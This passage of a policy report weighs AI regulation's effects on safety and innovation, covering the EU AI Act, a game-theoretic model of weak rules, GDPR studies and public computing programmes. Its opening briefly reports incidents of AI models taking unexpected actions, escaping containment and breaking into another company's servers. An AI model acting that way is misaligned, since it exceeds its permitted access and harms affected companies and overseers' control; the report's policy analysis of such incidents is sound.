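There are at least two ways around the exemption. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which could apply to a model that breaks into another company's servers. However, *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on medical AI, explains that this phrase refers to temporary trials with human participants and prior approval. Lawmakers had planned trials in mind, so an accidental escape fits the phrase awkwardly. A company that already uses an unreleased model for its everyday work arguably has a weaker claim to the exemption than one that is only testing it.

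Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She may be right, but the stakes are high because developers run their most demanding tests before release, often with safeguards removed. A broad exemption for this testing would exclude some of the most dangerous work from the law. Küsters proposes that the Commission clarify how developers should report incidents from such tests, through the Code of Practice, official guidance or a separate mechanism. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission also faces criticism within the EU for slow and poorly resourced enforcement.

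A successful investigation would establish that the law applies to internal testing. It would take longer to find out whether developers then contained their models better.

### Would companies have acted anyway?

Some developers have announced changes since the summer. Euractiv reports that in September OpenAI disclosed further cases of models taking unexpected actions and introduced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. It also reports that a few days earlier, the heads of several leading developers had agreed to strengthen their safety work, after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination. These announcements followed damaging publicity, warnings from current and former employees, and growing official scrutiny, so it is hard to attribute them to any one law. They also don't show that the companies have changed their conduct. Evidence of that would include extra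 tests, delayed releases and outside recommendations that a company adopted.

The Commission asked about part of this in August, requesting details of how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The answers could show how developers behave under the law, but measuring how much has changed would require comparable answers from before it applied.

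An opponent of regulation can object that developers would have done all this voluntarily. Several published safety frameworks before any law required them, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed their summer incidents. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies have also begun to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump laid out. If good conduct preceded the law, a high rate of compliance afterwards is weak evidence of the law's effect.

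The objection is fair for the publication of frameworks, but weaker elsewhere. Some developers did not answer the Commission's informal questions about copyright, and the AI Office found that the documents it received voluntarily after the hacks were insufficient. Outside researchers revealed the RubyGems incident. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the Hugging Face hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company might do that because it can't rely on its rivals to take the same precautions voluntarily, although it might also want to repair its reputation.

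SB 53 might offer a way to test the objection, because its heavier duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold. A researcher could compare developers above and below the threshold, before and after the law took effect, though the comparison would be crude with so few frontier developers. A law can also matter even if it changes nothing at first, by making it harder for a company to abandon a precaution later under competitive pressure.

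### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A safety rule for one company can leave a product less safe, even with full compliance, if it allows another company to do less to make the product safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can happen, using a mathematical model in which a developer creates a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

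The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue from the finished product.
3. The developer builds the model and chooses how much to invest in its safety.
4. The specialist adapts the model and can make it safer still.

Either company can withdraw, and then both earn nothing. Revenue is proportional to the safety of the finished product, while each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it contributes. In the simplest version, with revenue split equally, if the developer provides safety *d* and the finished product has safety *s*, the developer's profit is s/2 − d² and the specialist's is s/2 − (s − d)².

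Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.5, because contributing more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. If the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 0.49. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it takes part. The developer collects half the revenue at no cost and earns more than before. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, even though both companies comply with the rule.

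The drop in that example is small, but the same formulas can produce larger drops. Every row of the table keeps the equal split. The second and fourth rows are additions to the examples that Laufer and colleagues analyse.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
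| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the developer and the specialist split revenue equally, a minimum safety level between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by leaving the work to the specialist. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety, because the finished product has to meet it. It can still reduce the specialist's profit to zero, and in this example a minimum above 2 would make the product unprofitable and end the project. The range of minimums that reduce safety is wider when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue.

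The last row is the most favourable to regulation. Both companies earn more than they would without rules, and the product is twice as safe. They could not get this result by promising it to each other, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would profit by doing less than it had agreed. A binding rule prevents the specialist from doing less. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

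They also simulate a version with one developer and three specialists, in which companies choose both safety and performance. A rule for the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe and lowers total safety. Rules for both the developer and the specialists avoid this effect and make the least safe product safer.

All of this depends on the strong assumptions that buyers pay more for safer products, everyone complies, and a single number captures safety. It also assumes that the specialist can add to the developer's safety work but cannot undo it, whereas in practice adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards. The game has only one developer, so it leaves out the race between developers that worries many advocates of regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules for specialists can backfire across a wide class of such games, but they do not test whether any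 real law has backfired.

The result is most relevant to proposals that would regulate only the uses of AI. California's law regulates only the underlying models, and the EU regulates both. Neither closely matches the model behind the result, because most of their requirements concern assessment and disclosure rather than a measurable minimum of safety.

### What aviation's record can and cannot show

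It will be hard to tell from accident figures whether frontier AI laws reduce catastrophic harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a law halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe rises from about 90% to 95%, so that outcome is likely with or without the law. Smaller incidents are more frequent, but a law that requires reporting them may increase the recorded number even while the true number falls.

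Commercial aviation has a much longer safety record, and a very good one. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated with a co-author in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, the rate was one for every 13.7 million, about 39 times lower. Over the same decades, governments certified aircraft, airlines and pilots before they could carry passengers, and investigators studied the causes of crashes. Engines, navigation and warning systems also improved greatly.

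It is difficult to divide the credit among these causes because each one affected the others. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The US regulator then required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Engineers had already invented the device, the crash demonstrated the need for it, and the rule required it in aircraft whose owners had not bought it.

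Comparing airline safety across countries gives limited evidence about the effect of regulation. In Barnett's figures for 2018 to 2022, the risk of death per boarding was about 36 times higher in the most dangerous group of countries than in the safest. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same types of aircraft, so better aircraft can't fully explain the gap. But the countries also differ in wealth, airports and pilot training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regulation.

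Küsters points out that aviation's accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. Incidents during testing have caused much difficulty under the AI Act, and Küsters doubts whether the AI Office has the mandate and resources to cover them as aviation's investigators do.

Certification has sometimes failed. The US regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Frontier AI laws such as SB 53 depend even more on developers' assessments of their own products.

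## Does regulation slow innovation?

Even a rule that makes AI safer can do more harm than good if it keeps useful products or new companies out of the market. Economists have found both effects in other industries, mostly among small firms, but there is much less evidence on AI laws. The effects also depend heavily on the type of rule, because a duty to publish a document burdens a developer far less than a duty to wait for approval.

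### How rules can slow innovation or help it

Companies that comply with a rule spend money on lawyers, auditors and paperwork that could have gone into research. Much of this cost is the same for companies of any size. A rule that costs $5 million a year takes half the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but only 1% of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. Rules that require approval also add delay. Uncertainty about what a rule means can delay an investment before the rule even applies, and the expected costs, delays and uncertainty can deter an entrepreneur from starting a company. Deterred entry is the hardest effect to measure because there are no records of companies that were never started.

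Regulation can also help innovation. Customers may be more willing to buy from a company that outsiders have checked, and engineers know what to aim for when a standard is clear. When one rule replaces many, companies don't have to meet each jurisdiction's demands separately. *The EU AI Act*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument for Europe, which has a single rulebook, while almost 40 American states have their own AI rules. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, add that companies invest with more confidence when they expect a policy to last.

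Researchers can't measure innovation directly, so they use proxies. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, count investments in young technology companies, which reflect what investors expect to succeed. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, count the apps that enter or leave Google's app store, including trivial ones. Tomić and Dragičević mainly use patents, as do Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*. A patent records an invention, which may never become a product. All these measures miss much of what a frontier developer does, since it may keep a new training method secret and release a few important models a year instead of hundreds of small products.

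### Investment and apps after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect across the EU on 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, requires informed consent for much data collection, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. Economists have studied this privacy law's effects on technology companies far more closely than the effects of any AI law.

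Jia and colleagues compared venture investment in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the American change from the European one and assumes that the two would otherwise have moved together. Their first version, with data up to September 2018, found 17.6% fewer weekly deals in the EU relative to the United States, and 39.6% less money in the average deal. The published version covers January 2014 to April 2019. It found 26.1% fewer monthly deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher. The fall was 34% for early-stage deals and about 31% for companies that rely heavily on data. A privacy law should affect data-heavy companies most, so their larger-than-average fall makes the GDPR a more likely cause.

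The method can exaggerate the loss if investors moved their money from Europe to the United States. Suppose each had 100 deals a month, and the law led investors to move ten of Europe's deals to the United States. Europe would have 90 deals and the United States 110, so the estimated effect would be a loss of 20 deals, twice Europe's actual loss. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, which suggests that such moves don't explain the whole effect. Part of the effect may have been temporary, since the fall in deals was larger in the first six months than in the next six.

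A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), added a third comparison, between industries that use a lot of personal data and those that use less, which helps rule out causes that affected all European companies at once. In the data-heavy European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% relative to the others. American investors also led fewer deals. The GDPR may therefore have left young companies with less money and less of the advice and contacts that come with a foreign lead investor.

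Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps disappeared from the store, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%. In their theoretical model, a developer launches an app only if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of making it. An app that costs $10,000 to make and is expected to earn $12,000 is worth launching, but not if the law adds $1,000 to the cost and takes $2,000 off the revenue.

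Developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, so some of the apps they abandon would have been hits. In line with this, the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps, before counting any gain in privacy.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of these apps itself. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps must support newer versions of Android, and it was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. Its store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes but thought they came at the wrong time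 to explain the exits.

The Oxford objection seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps. The law covered iPhone apps too, so Apple's store should also have lost many if the law was the main cause. The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to other causes, although Google was changing how it reviewed and ranked apps at the time. Some direct evidence comes from a survey of 650 German developers, in which one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The law clearly stopped some products, but the store data probably overstate how many.

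### French firms with 49 employees

Aghion and colleagues used a 50-employee threshold in French law to isolate the effect of regulation on innovation. A company with 49 employees can, by not growing, avoid having to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, establish a health and safety committee and deal with a union representative.

Aghion and colleagues studied about 182,000 firms between 1994 and 2007 that had 10 to 100 employees at the start. The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size but dips just below 50 employees. Firms near that threshold might differ for reasons other than regulation, so the researchers ran a second test on about 20,600 manufacturers that export. A firm that sells car parts to China, for example, has more reason to innovate when Chinese demand for them jumps. Exporters generally patented more after such a jump, but those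 with 45 to 49 employees responded much less.

Aghion and colleagues then fitted a model of the whole economy to these patterns. It implies that the rules have the same effect as a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but the dip below 50 employees is visible in the raw data.

The rules reduced only incremental innovation. Aghion and colleagues judged whether a patent was incremental by how often later patents cited it and how novel its text was. A firm that has to pay the cost of crossing the threshold has a reason to aim for a big success. After the GDPR, by contrast, successful apps disappeared along with unsuccessful ones. An app developer often can't tell an ambitious project from a minor one in advance, though an established manufacturer may be able to.

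AI laws have thresholds too. The EU's heavier duties begin at 10^25 operations of training compute, so a developer could train a slightly smaller model to avoid them. A frontier developer would give up capability to avoid duties that cost little relative to its budget, but a smaller company might find the trade worthwhile.

### Can strict rules prompt innovation?

Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, argue that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovations that repay some or all of the cost of compliance, a claim known as the Porter hypothesis. Critics usually object that a profit-seeking company would already have found any improvement that pays for itself. Porter and van der Linde reply that managers have limited time and information, so a rule can direct them to savings they have overlooked.

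One of their examples is Raytheon, an electronics company that had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists first thought this was impossible, but they found a reusable substitute that cut costs and improved the average quality of the boards. The jewellery maker Robbins faced closure for breaching its waste-water permits. It spent $220,000 on a system that recycles water, less than half the price of a conventional treatment plant, and saved more than $115,000 a year.

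Success stories like these can't show how often a rule pays for itself. Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in the same journal that it rarely does. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they pointed out that Americans spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, while estimated savings came to less than $2 billion.

Economists have since split the hypothesis into several versions. The weak version, which claims only that regulation causes some innovation, has reasonable support. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezlepretre, 2016) found that the EU's carbon market raised low-carbon innovation by as much as 10% among the companies it regulated, without reducing their other patents. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, which pools 58 papers, found that regulation had a positive effect on green innovation. It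 also found some support for the narrow version, that flexible rules can foster innovation.

The strong version of the Porter hypothesis is that innovation prompted by environmental regulation makes companies or countries more competitive overall. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, collected more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications, and the most common result was no statistically significant effect in either direction. Positive effects were more likely for whole regions or countries than for individual firms, perhaps because the money some companies spend on compliance is income for others.

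Polluters could save money because pollution is often wasted material they had paid for. Some AI safety work may similarly pay for itself. A test that catches an AI agent deleting a customer's files also makes the product better. A test of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons offers customers much less, so the Porter hypothesis is least likely to hold for the work that matters most for catastrophic risk. Regulation could still make such tests cheaper by creating a market for them.

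### What has the EU AI Act done so far?

The dispute over the AI Act's cost began before the Act was passed. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, predicted that the Commission's draft would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers behind the Commission's own cost study replied that this estimate applied their figures to far too many companies. In an early survey of 113 start-ups and seven venture funds, reported by ActuIA, only 65% of the start-ups had known about the law beforehand. The cost dispute is now mostly of historical interest because the 2021 draft had no specific duties for general-purpose models.

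More recently, Tomić and Dragičević used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to compare innovation before and after the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act. European patenting did not fall in absolute terms after any of them, and the EU did better than the United States in AI. But the AI Act arrived alongside large subsidies, including a €43 billion programme for computer chips, so patenting may have grown despite the Act. The February 2026 data are also too early to show the effect of compliance, because duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 and patent applications usually stay secret for 18 months. At most, the data reflect how companies reacted to the prospect of the law.

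The GDPR came without matching subsidies, which makes it a cleaner test of how regulation affects innovation. The number of European patents in privacy technology fell relative to other regions, but the number of high-quality ones rose. That fits the French finding that regulation mainly deters minor inventions.

There is less systematic evidence on products. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation, and 60% had not. The developers mostly blamed data handling and safety checks, so older laws probably explain some of these changes. Techzine's *AI Act*, a trade-press commentary, notes that Google's chatbots tend to reach Europe late. Meta and Apple have also withheld AI products and blamed European rules.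 Apple attributed its 2024 delay to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Companies that want weaker rules have a reason to publicise such delays, but customers in Europe did have to wait.

Clear rules may also attract investment. Soares (2026) studied the EU's regulation of cryptocurrency companies, which replaced differing national rules. Quarterly venture funding for the regulated start-ups rose by 7% to 9% relative to similar companies in California, Hong Kong and Singapore. Funding for late-stage companies rose by 14% to 17%, while early-stage funding did not change significantly. Late-stage companies may have gained most because they could afford the new licences.

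Few figures exist for the cost of complying with American state laws on frontier AI, because the laws are new. The extra cost is probably small for the largest companies, since the laws mainly require documents and reports, some of which these companies already published.

### Why Europe's lag proves little

The United States has many more leading AI companies than the EU and fewer rules for them, but the rules are not the only difference that could explain the gap. American companies also have access to more venture capital, for reasons that have little to do with AI law. *GDPR and Home Bias* counts 137 American venture funds larger than $1 billion since 2013, against 11 in the EU. European funds raised about $794 billion less than American funds over that period. Even if the laws had been identical, a young company that needed billions of dollars for computing would have found it easier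 to raise the money in America.

Tomić and Dragičević estimate that strict regulation explains about 2% of the gap between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of the economy. They attribute the rest to structural factors such as the depth of capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding. The true share could be higher, because decades of regulation may have helped shape Europe's industries and capital markets. Even so, the estimate is little evidence that repealing the AI Act would close the gap.

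Comparisons over time can also mislead. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that the median score of 27 countries on one published index was positive from 2018 to 2020, negative from 2021 to 2023, and higher in 2024 and 2025 than in any of those years. Such figures could make the AI Act appear to have caused a slump if its effect is dated from its proposal in 2021, or a boom if it is dated from its adoption in 2024. Neither comparison would separate the effect of the law from the effects of the pandemic, interest rates or the release of ChatGPT.

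### Two kinds of error

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by holding back a good one, and drug regulators have done both. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already sold in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few of them were American.

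Congress responded in 1962 by requiring drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the law passed, and he blamed the law. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that some of the missing drugs would not have worked.

Drug regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because victims of a harmful drug can testify before Congress, while patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it could have saved them. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which made approval faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the change saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Some of the earlier delay had come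 from a shortage of reviewers, which more money could fix without lowering the standard of proof.

The same reasoning applies to testing an AI model before release. Let B be the public benefit of the model per month, m the length of the test in months, p the probability that the model is dangerous, s the probability that the test detects this, and H the harm the test would then prevent. The test is worth the delay if psH > mB. Suppose a three-month test would detect half of all dangerous models, each month of use is worth $100 million, and a dangerous model would cause $50 billion of harm. The delay costs $300 million, so the test is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1.2%. Nobody knows p that precisely for a new frontier model, so people who agree on the formula can still disagree about the policy.

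Critics of strict regulation often cite nuclear power as a case where caution causes deaths. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. If safety rules delay the reactor by a year and coal plants supply the electricity instead, roughly 190 more people die.

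Losing nuclear power seems to increase deaths. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's closure of its reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. But Germany closed them by political decision after Fukushima, not because safety rules had made them too expensive. The evidence that safety rules stopped new reactors is weaker. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that the cost of American containment buildings had more than doubled since 1976, and that safety regulation explained only part of the rise.

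When regulators delay an AI model, customers can usually keep using the previous one, which is a safer substitute than coal is for nuclear power. The loss is whatever the new model would have added during the delay, which could still be large if it would speed up medical research. Germany's decision also shows that one accident can damage an industry more than years of regulation, so a rule that prevents an AI disaster might protect innovation too.

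### Permissionless innovation

Advocates of permissionless innovation want people to be free to try new technologies by default, and governments to deal with harms as they appear. Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, traces this view's American history in *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Governance in the Obama-Trump Years*. In 1997 the Clinton administration declared that the private sector should lead the internet's development. Search engines, social media and smartphones were therefore "born free", in Thierer's phrase, and the Obama and first Trump administrations took a similar approach to AI.

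Thierer objects to prior approval mainly because software changes constantly. In 2020 the Commission was considering whether developers should have a product assessed again after a substantial update. Drug companies sell the same molecule for decades, but an AI developer may improve a model every few weeks, and each new assessment could delay an improvement. Thierer prefers soft law, such as guidance, voluntary standards and agreements between government and industry. The US Department of Transportation used soft law for driverless cars, publishing its guidance in numbered versions.

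The success of the American internet is not strong evidence that regulation slows innovation, because the United States also had deep capital markets, strong universities and a large domestic market with one language. Thierer describes how, from the late 1960s, federal regulators left computer services largely alone while keeping tight control of telephone monopolies. Those controls made it harder for the telephone companies to block new services that depended on their lines, so regulating a powerful incumbent may have helped newcomers to innovate.

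A more basic problem is that learning from mistakes only works if the mistakes are small enough to recover from. A bad search engine loses its users, but a model that helps someone start a pandemic could kill many people before any government reacts, and a court could not undo the harm by awarding damages. This is a good argument for prior checks on the few models that might cause a catastrophe, but it does not justify similar checks on a start-up's customer-service chatbot. Thierer's default is reasonable for most uses of AI.

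### Do findings about small firms apply to frontier developers?

The studies of the GDPR and of French labour law mostly concern small companies, whereas a few very large companies develop most frontier models. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* reports that very large deals made up about 73% of global AI investment by value. If the value of all other deals fell by 26.1%, as the number of European deals did after the GDPR, total investment would fall by only about 7%. The number of deals is therefore a better guide to the variety of companies than to the amount of money invested in AI.

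Compliance costs matter much less to large companies than to small ones, but delay can cost large companies more than compliance does. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a rule that costs $5 million a year takes 0.025% of revenue. If a new model would raise that revenue by 10%, each month of delay would cost about $167 million. California's law lets a developer release a model without permission, so it is unlikely to slow the largest companies much. A licensing law could slow them considerably, especially if the licensing authority were short of staff.

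The small-firm findings apply more directly to new laboratories than to established developers. A new laboratory with little revenue is exempt from California's heavier duties, but it would need approval under any licensing law that applied to all powerful models. It would also have fewer products bringing in money while it waited. Established developers might then face less competition, which could slow innovation even if they all complied easily.

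A law can affect start-ups that build on other companies' models even if it does not regulate them. INFORMS notes that many young companies relied on large platforms to guide their GDPR compliance, which may have raised their costs. If a regulator delays a frontier model's release by three months, every start-up waiting to build on it is delayed too.

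## What can publicly funded computing and models do?

A government that wants safer AI without further burdening small companies can supply some of what AI research needs, such as computing power, data or finished models. Several governments do this, and thousands of researchers and students have benefited. But the programmes' budgets are tiny compared with private spending, and they place no obligations on the companies that build frontier models.

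### Four forms of public AI

With subsidised compute, the state pays some or all of the cost of using machines that somebody else owns. Researchers apply, reviewers judge their projects, and successful applicants get a number of hours on the machines. A government can start quickly because it doesn't have to build anything.

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that a publicly owned computer takes longer to set up than rented computing but can cost less in the long run. Suppose an AI chip costs $50,000, including its share of the network and building, and a cloud company rents out the same chip for $2 an hour. Renting it around the clock costs about $17,500 a year, so buying pays off in just under three years, not counting electricity and staff. If researchers need the chip only half the time, buying takes almost six years to pay off, and by then the chip is nearly obsolete.

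Public datasets are easier to share than chips because any number of people can copy a dataset, while a chip's users must divide its limited time. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $83 million in awards for research data infrastructure in 2026.

Governments can also fund a public model and then publish it or run it as a service. Vincent and colleagues see a scientific advantage in this. Researchers who test a private model often can't tell whether one model or several produced an answer, or which filters altered it, so they may misread their results. The operator of a public model could let them check how its answers were produced. A partly public example is under way in the United States, where the non-profit Allen Institute for AI is building fully open models for science with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia.

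### The American programme

In 2023 the federal National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force published *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, its plan for NAIRR, which would serve American academics, non-profit organisations and small companies. The plan set aside $2.25 billion of its $2.6 billion budget for computing, data and other resources. The government would invest $750 million every two years to keep the equipment up to date. An independent organisation would manage the programme for $55 million to $65 million a year.

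The existing programme is much smaller. NSF launched a pilot in January 2024 with help from companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. It was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* that NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run it, or $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force wanted for management. The money pays for operations, not research or hardware, according to GrantExec's summary of the call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

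NSF is also spending $100 million on regional computing hubs, starting with ten, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). For comparison, the agency's whole office for advanced computing awarded $249 million in fiscal year 2025 (NSF, 2026). The task force had wanted an average of $433 million a year for NAIRR alone.

The pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, by NSF's count, but demand exceeded supply from the start. When NSF announced the first 35 projects in 2024, reviewers had approved 50, and NSF's director said the agency lacked the resources to support them all, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

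Some projects in the NAIRR pilot concern safety. According to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, doctoral students at the University of Utah are using the pilot to test the reliability of compressed language models, which cost less to run than the originals. Much of the other work is general science, including protein research by the Nobel laureate David Baker. The number of projects shows that researchers wanted the resources, but it does not show whether their work made any AI system safer.

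Future funding is uncertain. The president's 2027 budget request would cut NSF by 54%, with substantial cuts to AI programmes, according to the Association of American Universities. The same request includes $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, according to Duke University's *PRESIDENT RELEASES FY 27 BUDGET REQUEST*. Congress can reject both proposals. A Senate bill summarised by Congress Docket would give NAIRR a permanent basis in law.

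### California's unbuilt computer

One California statute, the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), both sets out the duties of frontier developers (section 2) and provides for a public cloud computing cluster called CalCompute (section 3).

The developer duties are already in force, but section 3 takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and the statute appropriated no money for it. Even if funded, the section would only set up a 14-member consortium to write a plan for CalCompute, due on 1 January 2027.

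The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), from late May, listed five items for the responsible agency, none of them named CalCompute. The legislature could have added money later. The UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, says nobody can form the consortium without an appropriation. A non-profit that also calls itself CalCompute has asked donors for about $13,700 to write the plan.

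A practical weakness of building shared infrastructure is that a public computer needs funding every year, whereas a legislature can impose a duty on companies with one vote and make them pay most of the cost.

Ball thinks a state is the wrong level of government for this work because California would favour its own institutions, compete with other states for scarce chips and struggle to find experienced staff. A commentary in CalMatters (2025) argues that CalCompute could be a template for federal action. It cites New York's Empire AI, a $400 million computing project run by a consortium of universities.

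### Europe, India and Switzerland

The EU's AI factories are supercomputing centres that give researchers and start-ups computing time and expert help, often for free. The EU had chosen 19 by October 2025. One is built around JUPITER, a German supercomputer that cost about €500 million. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", much larger sites intended for training the most advanced models.

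In March 2024 India's government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for a national AI programme that includes computing, datasets and support for Indian models. Private companies own the chips, and the government subsidises their use so that start-ups and researchers pay less than a dollar an hour.

Switzerland has gone furthest towards a public frontier-style model. In September 2025 two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They published the model's weights, training methods and intermediate versions from the training run. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so Apertus needed about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk,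 and about a sixteenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

The chips in the table are not all of the same generation, so the numbers are only a rough guide to computing power.

| Computing resource | AI chips | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University, early 2024 | Several hundred | University |
| Alps, the computer used for Apertus | About 10,800 | Swiss public body |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | European and German public bodies |
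| India's subsidised pool, late 2025 | About 38,000 | Mostly private companies |
| One planned EU gigafactory | About 100,000 | Public-private partnership |
| Meta, plan for the end of 2024 | 350,000 | Private company |

### What does a public budget buy?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by October 2026, The Next Web reported. That is over 1,100 times the full NAIRR budget, but the comparison is unfair because their total includes energy, some unrelated items and leases of up to 30 years. Spread evenly over 30 years, the total would still be $100 billion a year, about 230 times NAIRR's planned annual budget.

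At $50,000 a chip, one of the task force's $750 million investments would buy 15,000 chips. A reasonable figure for an Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, is 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations for a single model would occupy all 15,000 chips for a little over six months, leaving none for other users.

If 800 projects shared the chips equally, each would have about 19, which could perform 2.4 × 10^23 operations in a year, about 1/400 of California's threshold. The task force wanted NAIRR both to serve many users and to train very demanding models, but on these figures its budget could cover only one of these at a time.

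Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so 13 can hold the model, and a project with 19 could run it and examine its internal workings. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens with the same 19 chips would take almost four centuries, if the model used all its parameters for every token.

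### Which safety research needs frontier scale?

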